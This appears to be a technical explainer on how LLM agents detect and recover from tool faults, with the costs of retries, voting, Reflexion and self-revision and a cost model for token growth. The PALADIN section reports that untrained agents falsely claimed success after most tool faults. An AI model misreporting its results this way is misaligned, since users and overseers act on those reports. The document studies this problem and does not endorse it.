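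Keeping a running total is far simpler than real agent work, where a tool may report an error, so Sinha and colleagues also read another team's notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that repeated or snowballing mistakes of this kind contributed to about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, the household game, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These figures are rough because deciding whether a step was a mistake often takes judgement, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is still just as hard.

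### What each design can use to notice an error

In a reasoning-only run, the model can reread its argument and find mistakes in logic or arithmetic, and reasoning models do this kind of work very reliably. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the total of many numbers in one go, GPT-5 could add 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy. If the errors were independent, that would be about one error per 10,000 additions. That task gave the model all the numbers it needed, but rereading doesn't help when the model has a fact wrong, such as what Apple designed its remote for.

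This difference appears in the failures that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand in 2022. They randomly sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from each of two designs and recorded how each run had succeeded or failed.

| Outcome | Reasoning-only | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning and facts | 86 | 94 |
| Correct answer, false reasoning or facts | 14 | 6 |
| Failure from invented reasoning or facts | 56 | 0 |
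| Failure from other reasoning errors, including loops | 16 | 47 |
| Failure from useless search results | – | 23 |
| Right answer in different words from the reference | 28 | 29 |

*Per cent of correct runs in the first two rows, and of incorrect runs in the others.*

In the sample, invented facts caused most of the reasoning-only failures and none of the interleaved ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The difference among correct answers is less certain because 14% and 6% of 50 runs are only seven and three runs.

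The interleaved agent also frequently failed by repeating the same thoughts and actions, unable to get out of the loop. Yao and colleagues counted these loops among the reasoning errors, so their exact share is unknown. They suspected that the loops occurred because their method of generating text always chose the most probable token. Once a context contains the same thought and action twice, a third repetition may well be the most probable continuation, much as errors led to more errors in the running totals.

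The agent also had trouble recovering from useless search results because it struggled to write a better query. Extra steps seldom helped, and fewer than 1% of its correct HotpotQA answers came from runs that used all seven permitted steps.

An acting-only agent receives the same observations as an interleaved one. It can respond to a clear error message without writing a thought. In the Apple Remote example, it chose another page after a search failed. It has more trouble when it has to infer from several observations that something is wrong. In one ALFWorld game, it needed a pepper shaker and kept acting as if there were one in a sink basin, although its observations showed that there wasn't.

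Losing track of subgoals has a similar cause. To put a clean pan on a table, an agent has to find the pan, wash it and carry it over. An interleaved agent can write that it has washed the pan and should now go to the table, and this note stays in its context. An acting-only agent has only its past commands and their results, so at every step it has to work out again which parts of the task it has completed. If it gets this wrong, it may search for a pan it is already holding, and it has no written subgoal in its context that would reveal the mistake.

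### An experiment with faulty tools

The 2022 results come from tools that worked as intended. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made tools fail on purpose and measured separately whether agents noticed the failure, changed course and recovered. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools run as small programs on the tester's own computer. The tools include a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service.

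In each trial with a fault, a program between the agent and its tools interfered once, in one of four ways. A call could time out, a tool could become unavailable, or a tool could reject a call as if one of its parameters had been renamed. Each of these three faults produced an error message. The fourth produced none, because the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing.

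Kraishan tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on and off, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted 24 tasks twice under every fault and twice with no fault, with at most 15 tool calls per attempt. Including a second round for the Claude pair, there were 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded from the analysis 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

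Noticing was measured with a separate language model, which read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which trials contained a fault, and its judgments matched a person's on 86% of a sample. An agent counted as recovered if it left the files, accounts and bookings in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task.

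| Fault | Noticed (%) | Recovered (%) | Called one tool three or more times in a row (%) | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 | – | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 | 21.4 | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 | 12.5 | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 1.85 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 | 22.2 | 0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8% of the wrong values. The second figure flatters them, because they also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had worked correctly. If they raise the same share of groundless complaints about wrong values, they really detected only

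(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44%

of them. The difference doesn't come from when the faults occurred, since timeouts and wrong values both typically appeared at the second step.

The recovery rates should also be compared with fault-free runs, because pairs of those runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that rate.

Agents recovered from wrong values about as often as from timeouts, but the measure of recovery covers only what the agent did to its environment. An agent that read a wrong account balance and reported it to the user would count as recovered if it changed nothing in the environment.

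### Did reasoning help agents recover?

Kraishan compared the models within each pair on the same tasks and faults.

| Pair | Noticed | Changed course | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.2 → 82.0 | 70.8 → 75.2 | 68.3 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek | 82.5 → 78.6 | 65.9 → 74.6 | 42.1 → 38.9 |
| Qwen3 | 84.0 → 67.5 | 74.8 → 92.6 | 46.6 → 44.2 |

*Per cent of trials with a fault, without reasoning → with reasoning.*

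In all three pairs, the reasoning model noticed fewer faults and changed course more often. Averaged over 450 matched trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed course 10.4 points more often. They also recovered 2.4 points less often, but that difference could easily be chance. Much of the pattern comes from the Qwen3 pair, and the differences for the other two pairs are less certain. DeepSeek-R1 was also at a disadvantage because it sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the program could not run.

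Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model find another action to try more than it helps the model check a result. The findings could also reflect how noticing was measured, because an agent that notices a fault but writes nothing about it is counted as having missed it. If reasoning models comment less before they move on, they will seem less observant than they are.

Changing course is also hard to interpret, because it counts any next call that differs from the one that failed. After a timeout, repeating the call is often sensible, but it doesn't count. After a wrong value, an agent that hasn't noticed the error will carry on with the next part of the task, which does count. A higher rate is therefore not necessarily better. The recovery figures avoid both problems, and they show no benefit from reasoning.

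This result is compatible with the larger benefits that interleaved agents had in 2022. The models without reasoning could still write text between their calls and were instructed to work step by step, so they were not strictly acting-only. The reasoning models were also limited to 2,048 tokens for their thoughts. The experiment tests whether a reasoning model handles faults better than a current model that already writes short comments.

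Across all trials, agents recovered about as often when they noticed a fault (55.6%) as when they didn't (55.7%). That comparison mixes faults that agents rarely notice but easily recover from with faults they often notice but have trouble recovering from. Among trials with the same fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but the link was too weak to rule out chance once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models. An agent can recover from a fault it never noticed, for instance if the wrong value doesn't affect anything it does later, so the product of three probabilities is a simplification.

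Loops of the kind seen in 2022 were rare. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials. They usually changed the details of the request, and sent the identical call three times in a row in fewer than 2% of trials. Repeated calls do not always indicate a problem, since a task may require several calls to one tool. Kraishan also did not count them in runs without faults, so these rates have no baseline. Repeated calls can still use up the agent's limit of 15 calls. Between 25% and 32% of trials with a fault reached that limit, compared with 23% of those without.

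In the second round with the two Claude models, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The instruction made no clear difference. The models detected 60.6% of the wrong values without it and 59.6% with it.

### Finding another way to the goal

The missing tool was as easy to notice as a timeout but much harder to recover from, because the agent needed another way to do the job. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined this difficulty in more detail with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. The researchers worked out every valid sequence of tools for each task in advance and tested nine models.

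Some tool faults produce an error message, while others return a correctly formatted result that makes no sense, such as a negative price or the weather for the wrong city. A fault may also be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. An agent recovers if it tries again after a temporary fault or finds another way to do the task after a permanent one. If there is no other way, it should stop and report the problem.

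| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81 | 38 |
| Senseless result | 28 | 18 |

*Average recovery rates in per cent, for agents warned that tools may fail.*

Recovery was 37 percentage points lower on average when there was no error message. This agrees with Kraishan's finding that agents pay more attention to error messages than to the content of a result. The failure is more striking here because Zhu and colleagues designed the false results so that common sense was enough to recognise them.

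The top row shows a separate problem. Agents recovered from permanent faults less than half as often as from temporary ones, although both came with an equally visible message. Repeating the call was enough to recover from a temporary fault, and agents usually did so.

Success depended heavily on whether another route existed. Without a warning about faults, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68% of tasks with a permanent, visible fault when a single substitute was available. When there was no substitute, it ended the task correctly only 5% of the time, partly because the instructions told agents to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping as an option.

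Agents did better with a longer prompt that included a warning that tools might fail, a note that other combinations of tools might work, and instructions to look for missing fields and unreasonable values and to stop and explain if nothing worked. When tools temporarily returned senseless results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 7% to 43% with this prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6% to 28%. Both were still far below their fault-free rates of 71% and 77%.

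The longer prompt may have helped more than Kraishan's one-line instruction for several reasons. It named particular signs of a fault and told the agent what to do about them, and the faults were easier to spot than a number that is 20% too high. Some of the gain also came from telling agents they could stop, because the scoring rewards stopping. A general request to check results is probably too vague to help much.

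Using a larger model was not a reliable way to improve recovery. Among the six open models tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success without faults, but only five points in recovery. Six models from different developers can't establish a general law, but the result suggests that developers need to work on recovery directly.

### What training changes

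One way to teach a model to recover from errors is to train it on runs that contain failures. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted faults into recorded tool-use runs and cut each run off where it failed. GPT-5 then wrote a continuation in which the agent deals with the fault. The researchers trained four open models on more than 50,000 such runs, with extra weight on the text that describes the repair.

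The trained agent also had a catalogue of more than 55 example faults, with a remedy for each. When a tool fails, a program finds the most similar example and the agent applies that example's remedy. After a timeout, the agent waits and tries again, waiting longer each time. If an access key is rejected, the agent stops and reports the problem, because trying again would be useless.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful runs only | Trained on repairs | Trained on repairs, with catalogue |
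|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

*Per cent of faults from which the agent recovered.*

For three of the four models, training on repairs raised recovery by 31 to 38 percentage points, while training on successful runs alone made much less difference. A model trained only on successful runs has no examples of what to do after a failure. Llama, the fourth model, gained as much from successful runs as from repairs.

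The catalogue added another 15 to 31 points, so training alone does not explain Gemma's reported improvement from about 24% to 90%. In another comparison, a second model checked every call made by an agent that had not been trained on repairs, and chose from prepared remedies. That agent recovered from between 63% and 90% of faults. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having a suitable remedy available, however the agent gets it.

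Training also reduced how often agents falsely reported success, from 82% of faults for the untrained Llama to 19% for the trained version with the catalogue. This may matter more to users than the recovery rate, because they can act on a reported failure.

The absolute figures may not carry over to real tools. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the repairs for training and graded the results, using guidelines that specified the expected remedy for each fault. An agent trained on those remedies has an advantage over one that finds a different but reasonable solution. Most faults in the catalogue also come with a message, so the results provide little evidence about faults that produce plausible but wrong values.

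In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared such training with and without written thoughts between calls, using two small models that learned to solve problems by writing and running code. To prepare the training runs, they made some calls fail, by damaging the code or replacing its result with an error, and had a reasoning model continue from there.

On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.3% when trained with thoughts and 15.0% without them. Qwen3-4B scored 36.2% with thoughts and 17.1% without. The interleaved versions also did better on all the other tests. But He and colleagues measured correct answers and did not count how often an agent recovered from an error. Thoughts also help with the mathematics itself, so better recovery could account for most of the gain or very little of it.

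They also compared keeping earlier thoughts in the context with deleting them after each call. Keeping them raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 2025 AIME problems from 25.8% to 30.0%, whereas deleting old turns had helped the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A mathematical solution, unlike a running total, builds on many earlier partial results, and an agent that loses them has to work them out again and may get them wrong.

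## When are retries, votes and revisions worth their cost?

Retries, votes and revisions are most worthwhile when a check outside the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a test that a program must pass. Without such a check, they help on some tasks but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. They use a lot of resources in agents, because another attempt usually repeats the tool calls.

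Retries, votes and revisions start once the system has an answer, unlike recovery within a run. In self-consistency, the system makes several independent attempts and returns the most common answer. In Reflexion, the agent writes a criticism of its failed attempt and starts again with that criticism in its context. In a revision, the model rereads the record of one attempt and uses the evidence in it to correct the answer, without calling more tools.

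If one attempt uses c tokens, a vote among k attempts uses about kc, even when the first answer was right. A retry adds another c tokens plus those used for the criticism, but only when the system judges that the attempt failed. A revision adds one call.

For a reasoning-only system, c covers a single call. An interleaved attempt takes several calls, each of which includes the record of earlier steps, so there is more to repeat. Some attempts can't be repeated, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file starts its next attempt from a changed situation.

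### Five methods compared

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) measured both accuracy and token use. A method is on the Pareto frontier if no other method beats it on one of these without doing worse on the other. The agent searched Wikipedia for HotpotQA and FEVER, and had a calculator for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off and ran with three random seeds.

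| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interleaved run (ReAct) | 38.3 (9,162) | 62.2 (3,508) | 75.7 (3,720) |
| One run, then a revision | 39.2 (12,399) | 63.7 (5,996) | 85.9 (4,752) |
| Vote among three runs | 44.4 (27,846) | 63.3 (10,752) | 79.2 (11,434) |
| Three runs, then a combined answer | 42.8 (35,398) | 66.7 (15,037) | 87.7 (13,945) |
| Reflexion, up to seven runs | 46.0 (46,567) | 78.4 (18,715) | 84.7 (5,676) |

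*Accuracy in per cent, with tokens per task in brackets. For the combined answer, a further call reads all three records.*

Dividing the extra tokens by the gain in accuracy gives the price of each additional correct answer. For Reflexion on HotpotQA it is

(46,567 − 9,162) / (0.460 − 0.383) ≈ 486,000 tokens

and for the revision on GSM8K it is 1,032 / 0.102, or about 10,100 tokens. One more correct answer therefore cost 48 times as much in the first case.

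Simhadri explains the difference by where the errors arise. Rereading can catch an arithmetic mistake but can't supply a fact that the search missed. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about self-criticism in general. The small gains from revision on HotpotQA and FEVER are well within the variation between seeds, so revision may not have helped on either benchmark.

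The study also concludes that repeated sampling is more worthwhile on reasoning tasks than on search tasks, but its results for plain voting don't support this. A vote among three runs gained 6.1 points on HotpotQA and only 3.5 on GSM8K. On HotpotQA, it used about 306,000 tokens per additional correct answer, fewer than Reflexion did. The large gains on GSM8K came from methods in which the model reread its work.

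### How much did Reflexion gain from the correct answers?

Simhadri's version of Reflexion compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so it never replaced a right answer with a wrong one or spent tokens retrying a task it had already solved. A real user has no answer key, and Simhadri warns that the method would be less accurate and cost more in practice. Its token use on HotpotQA would therefore be higher than 486,000.

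The advantage is largest on FEVER, where there are only three possible answers. A system that guessed at random, and heard after each guess whether it was right, would succeed within seven attempts with probability

1 − (2/3)⁷ ≈ 94%

Some of Reflexion's 16-point gain on FEVER could therefore come from eliminating wrong answers, though the agent did this poorly. Among the most expensive quarter of its FEVER runs in one seed, 97 failed, and in 84 of those the agent kept returning to the same answer.

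Long series of retries also produced few correct answers. In the same seed, the 30% of HotpotQA questions that used the most tokens accounted for at least 65% of Reflexion's token use and about a ninth of its correct answers. A limit of two or three attempts would have saved most of those tokens.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the original system, which has four parts. An actor attempts the task using either chain-of-thought or ReAct, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component uses the attempt and its score to write a note on what went wrong, and a memory keeps the latest one to three notes for the next attempt.

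In ALFWorld, the household game, the evaluator needed no answer key. It triggered a new attempt if the agent had taken more than 30 actions, or had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times. Over 12 rounds, the agent that kept notes completed 130 of 134 tasks, while an agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds. This comparison is a fair test of reflection, though it requires resetting the household after each failure.

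On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to retry. They reported a 20-point gain from reflection and found that retrying alone never solved a question that had failed the first time. But when *VRL-Bench* (2026) repeated the experiment on 100 HotpotQA questions, retries without notes raised success from 36% to 50%. An early lead for reflection could also disappear as the number of attempts grew. Some of the gain attributed to reflection may therefore come from the extra attempts.

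A note can also mislead the agent. *Honest Lying* (2026) found that Reflexion systematically misdiagnoses failures in tasks with many steps when it learns only that it failed. The agent has to guess which step was at fault, and a wrong guess stays in memory and influences later attempts.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, reasoning models usually came close to their best score after one or two rounds of reflection, whereas ordinary models often needed four or five. Some faults persisted through every round. DeepSeek-R1, for example, made correct tool calls no more often with Reflexion than without it.

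### When does a vote help?

A vote favours whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of three independent attempts is right with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each attempt has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority vote over three independent attempts raises the chance of success to 0.65, but if that chance is only 0.4, the vote lowers it to 0.35, and adding more attempts lowers it further. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems tested, because their individual attempts were wrong more often than right.

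Yao and colleagues used votes more selectively in 2022, with two rules for combining a ReAct agent with reasoning-only answers. Under the first rule, the system took a vote among 21 chains of thought only if the agent had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. Under the second, the system took the vote first and ran the agent only if no answer won at least half the votes.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
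|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Vote alone | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then a vote if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote, then ReAct if there is no majority | 34.2 | 64.6 |

*Per cent correct, with PaLM-540B.*

These combinations, the best prompted methods in the study, matched the accuracy of a 21-sample vote with three to five samples. Neither rule requires the correct answer, and the second sends the agent to Wikipedia only when the model's answers from memory disagree.

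However, agreement is an imperfect guide to when a vote will help. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two predictors, agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each token, and both failed. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) had more success with small models on mathematics, where voting turned a correct first answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems. A filter based on signals from the first answer skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and cut computation by 36% to 79%, while keeping an estimated 98% of the accuracy.

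Stronger models make fewer errors for a vote to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a set of mathematics problems with one chain of thought. Using 15 samples cost 15 times as much and raised accuracy by 1.6%. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accuracy peaked at around ten samples and fell beyond 15.

Agents also often produce a right answer but fail to choose it. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on searching, coding, reasoning and tool use. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by roughly half. Choosing an answer by voting, by judging each attempt separately or by comparing attempts in pairs gave a smaller gain, and accuracy sometimes fell as attempts were added. GPT-5 was generally a worse judge of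 the attempts than the models that made them.

### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

In 2023, retries and revisions were mostly not worth their cost on reasoning tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again, for up to two rounds. In one version the process stopped when the answer was correct, while in the other the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

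| Model and test | First answer | Stopped when correct | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

*Per cent correct. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.*

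Every gain from self-correction became a loss when the answer key was removed. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also argued that correction methods should be compared with a vote that uses the same number of responses. With nine responses each, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a simple vote scored 88.2%.

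They also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt, because the review supplied instructions that the prompt should have included. A weak starting point may similarly have inflated Simhadri's GSM8K result. The starting score of 75.7% is low for a 2025 model on a test where GPT-4 had reached 95.5% two years earlier. The agent also had about one failed call for every six problems, compared with one per hundred on HotpotQA, so the revision may partly have corrected errors caused by the agent's format.

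Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a formula for when revision pays. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

which is positive only if p < r / (r + d). A model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many correct answers to lose, so it has to be very good at leaving those alone.

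Results from newer models fall on both sides of this threshold. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside help. One test involved finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and changed no correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

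On multiple-choice questions from a difficult reasoning test, the same model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision breaks even when 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.38), or about 34%, of first answers are correct. The model's first answers were 35% correct, and revision lowered that to 34.5%.

Revision helped more on average across all five models, especially where answers were easy to check. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained between one and three points on the logic and reasoning tests. The blanket conclusion of 2023 therefore no longer holds. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote that used the same number of tokens, so their results don't show that revision is the best use of those tokens.

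A model also needs enough tokens to reconsider its answer. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a user challenged Qwen3-4B's answers without giving a reason. When the model could use at most 96 tokens in reply, its accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

For agents, the newest evidence is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 160 tasks in simulated apps, where actions have lasting effects. It completed 78 tasks without reviewing its progress and 55 when it did so after every two steps, and the reviews raised the average cost from 2.0 to 3.0 cents. The test covered only reviews during a run, so checking a finished answer might still help.

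### What an outside check adds

The same study has the clearest example of extra attempts being worth their cost. Five models each wrote two programs for 100 programming problems and submitted the one that passed more of the examples in the problem statement. Compared with a single attempt, this gained 31 correct solutions and lost none, for about twice the cost. GLM-5 improved most, from 66 problems solved to 81.

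When the models wrote three programs and chose one by their own judgement, they solved fewer problems than with a single attempt. In most of the cases where choosing lost a correct answer, the model had returned no usable choice. Submitting the first program in such cases raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 437 out of 500. Using the problem's examples to choose, rather than the model's judgement, raised it to 453 and cost less because the model did not have to judge the programs.

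Retries also work better when the feedback identifies the fault. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms that solve large optimisation problems by splitting them into parts. Retries that included a reflection succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh starts. After a checker had rejected the agent's method, 42 of 44 reflective retries passed that check, compared with 40 of 101 fresh starts. Most of the reflective retries that failed had been told only that the result missed its target. The reflective agent could also see its previous program, so the reflection may not explain all of the improvement.

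Even when a retry is worth its cost, a better model may be better value. On 60 hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 46 to 52 correct when it wrote three answers and picked one, at 17.6 cents per problem. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in a single attempt, at 10.3 cents per problem. DeepSeek's off-peak prices are about half as high, which would reduce the cost of its three attempts to 8.8 cents, so the better choice can depend on the time of day.

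## How do tokens and money grow with the number of steps?

An agent's cost grows faster than its number of steps because every call to the model includes all the earlier steps. Providers give a large discount on text they have recently processed, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it. In a 20-step example at common price ratios, an interleaved agent costs about 1.8 times as much as an acting-only one, so its thoughts save money only if they shorten the run by about a third. In long coding sessions, where the model rereads a huge context at every step, a thought adds relatively little to the cost, so thoughts can save money even if they shorten the run by much less.

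### Why reading grows with the square of the number of steps

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding program has to send the whole context again at every step. Suppose that the instructions, tool descriptions and task take up C₀ tokens, and that each step adds a thought of q tokens, an action of a tokens and an observation of r tokens. Call number t then reads this many tokens:

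C₀ + (t − 1)(q + a + r)

Over N steps, the agent reads a total of R tokens and writes W:

R = N · C₀ + (q + a + r) · N(N − 1)/2

W = N(q + a)

The factor N(N − 1)/2 arises because the model rereads the text of the first step in all N − 1 later calls, that of the second step in N − 2, and so on. When N doubles, this factor roughly quadruples, while the number of tokens written only doubles.

For an acting-only agent, q is zero. Both totals are smaller, but the number of tokens read still grows with the square of N because actions and observations accumulate. A reasoning-only system makes a single call, in which it reads C₀ tokens once and writes its reasoning and answer. Providers don't charge again for processing the tokens it has already written within that call, so the cost of writing is proportional to the length of the text.

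For example, in a 20-step run that starts with 2,000 tokens of context, each thought might be 150 tokens, each action 50 and each observation 300. The interleaved agent then reads 135,000 tokens in total and writes 4,000. Its context is only 11,500 tokens by the last call, so most of what it reads is text it has read before. The acting-only agent reads 106,500 tokens and writes 1,000.

### How a prefix cache reduces the cost

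A model computes intermediate results for each token in its context, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. The provider can store these results in a prefix cache. If the next call begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses the stored results and computes only the rest. Prefix caching works well for agents because they usually add text only at the end of the context.

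Let an ordinary input token cost 1, a cached token k and an output token m. In the first call, all C₀ tokens are new. In each later call, only the latest observation is new, since the model computed the results for its own thought and action while writing them. The number of new tokens is therefore

F = C₀ + r(N − 1)

and the whole run costs

F + k(R − F) + mW

The quadratic term is part of R, so caching multiplies it by k. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the term is a tenth as large, but it still grows with the square of N.

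With k = 0.1 and m = 5, the interleaved run costs as much as 40,430 ordinary input tokens:

7,700 + 0.1 × 127,300 + 5 × 4,000 = 40,430

The acting-only run costs

7,700 + 0.1 × 98,800 + 5 × 1,000 = 22,580

A reasoning-only call that writes 1,500 tokens costs 2,000 + 5 × 1,500 = 9,500. It could write about 7,700 tokens for the price of the interleaved run, but it still couldn't look anything up.

With every value except N filled in, the interleaved agent costs 2,750N + 250N² without a cache and 1,530 + 1,445N + 25N² with one. The cache delays the point at which the squared term overtakes the linear term from 11 steps to about 58. Even with the cache, a run of 200 steps costs 32 times as much as a run of 20.

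### When do thoughts save money?

Thoughts add 17,850 to the cost of the 20-step run, 15,000 for writing them and 2,850 for rereading them. Deleting each thought from the context after use, as Qwen's standard format does, would save only the rereading cost, which is at most 7% of the total.

Without a cache, writing the thoughts would cost the same, but rereading them would cost 28,500. The interleaved run would cost 155,000 in total and the acting-only run 111,500, so the interleaved run would cost 1.4 times as much instead of 1.8 times. Caching makes both agents much cheaper, but it discounts only the tokens they read. With caching, most of the cost of thoughts comes from writing them, so their share of the interleaved agent's bill rises from 28% to 44%.

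Twenty interleaved steps cost as much as about 31 acting-only steps, so thoughts of this length save money only if they shorten a 31-step run by more than 11 steps. Without the cache, the price of 20 interleaved steps would cover only 24 acting-only steps, and thoughts would save money if they shortened a 24-step run by five steps.

The ratios in the example are close to current list prices, except that OpenAI and Anthropic also charge for storing text in the cache, and Anthropic discounts cached tokens more on its newest big models. On its three GPT-6 models, OpenAI charges five times the input price for output, a tenth of it for cached tokens and 1.25 times it to store new text in the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same multiples for output and for storing text for five minutes, but cached tokens cost a twentieth of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth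 on Claude Fable 5.2.

| Prices | Interleaved, 20 steps | Acting-only, 20 steps | Ratio | Acting-only steps for the price of 20 interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 155,000 | 111,500 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Example: cached tokens at 0.1 | 40,400 | 22,600 | 1.8 | 31 |
| GPT-6 models: cached at 0.1, storing at 1.25 | 42,400 | 24,500 | 1.7 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5: cached at 0.05, storing at 1.25 | 36,000 | 19,600 | 1.8 | 34 |
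| Claude Fable 5.2: cached at 0.025, storing at 1.25 | 32,800 | 17,100 | 1.9 | 37 |

*Costs in ordinary input tokens of the model in question.*

The interleaved run costs about 42 cents on GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens, and about 26 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, at $8. The acting-only run costs about 25 cents on Astra and 14 cents on Fable. Larger discounts on cached tokens make every agent cheaper, but because they also reduce the cost of each extra step, thoughts have to save more steps to cover their own cost.

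Thoughts save that many steps in some settings but not in others. Sun and colleagues found that they reduced GPT-5.6-luna's calls from 21.5 to 5.4. With the token counts and prices of the example, that drop would cut the cost from about 24,700 to 10,100, and reasoning would still save money if each thought were 600 tokens long. The smaller reductions in calls for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *What Does a Harness Buy?* would leave the cost about the same in OpenCode and raise it by about 14% in Claude Code. These figures are only illustrations, since the real thoughts and observations had different lengths.

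A fair comparison also has to include the cost of failed runs. The best ALFWorld success rates in 2022 were 71% with thoughts and 45% without. If both agents took 20 steps at the example's prices, a completed task would cost about 57,000 with thoughts and 50,000 without, which is a much smaller gap than between single runs.

### What 600 coding runs cost

In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) applied the same account of caching to 600 published runs in which agents worked on real software problems. The runs came from two models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, each in two agent programs, OpenHands and SWE-agent. The median number of steps ranged from 60 to 134 across the four combinations of model and program. The published records contain the text of each run but no token counts, so Kumar and Pandey counted the tokens, rebuilt the context of every call and calculated how much of it an ideal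 cache would have supplied.

Tokens read from the cache made up 98.6% of all input. Pricing these runs without the cache would overstate their cost by a factor of 7.1 on average. The factor rose from 5.3 for runs of fewer than 40 steps to 8.0 for runs of more than 130, because agents reread more in longer runs. For the interleaved agent in the 20-step example, the factor is 3.8.

Kumar and Pandey then measured how cost depended on the number of steps. The best fit was a power law:

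cost ∝ N^1.23

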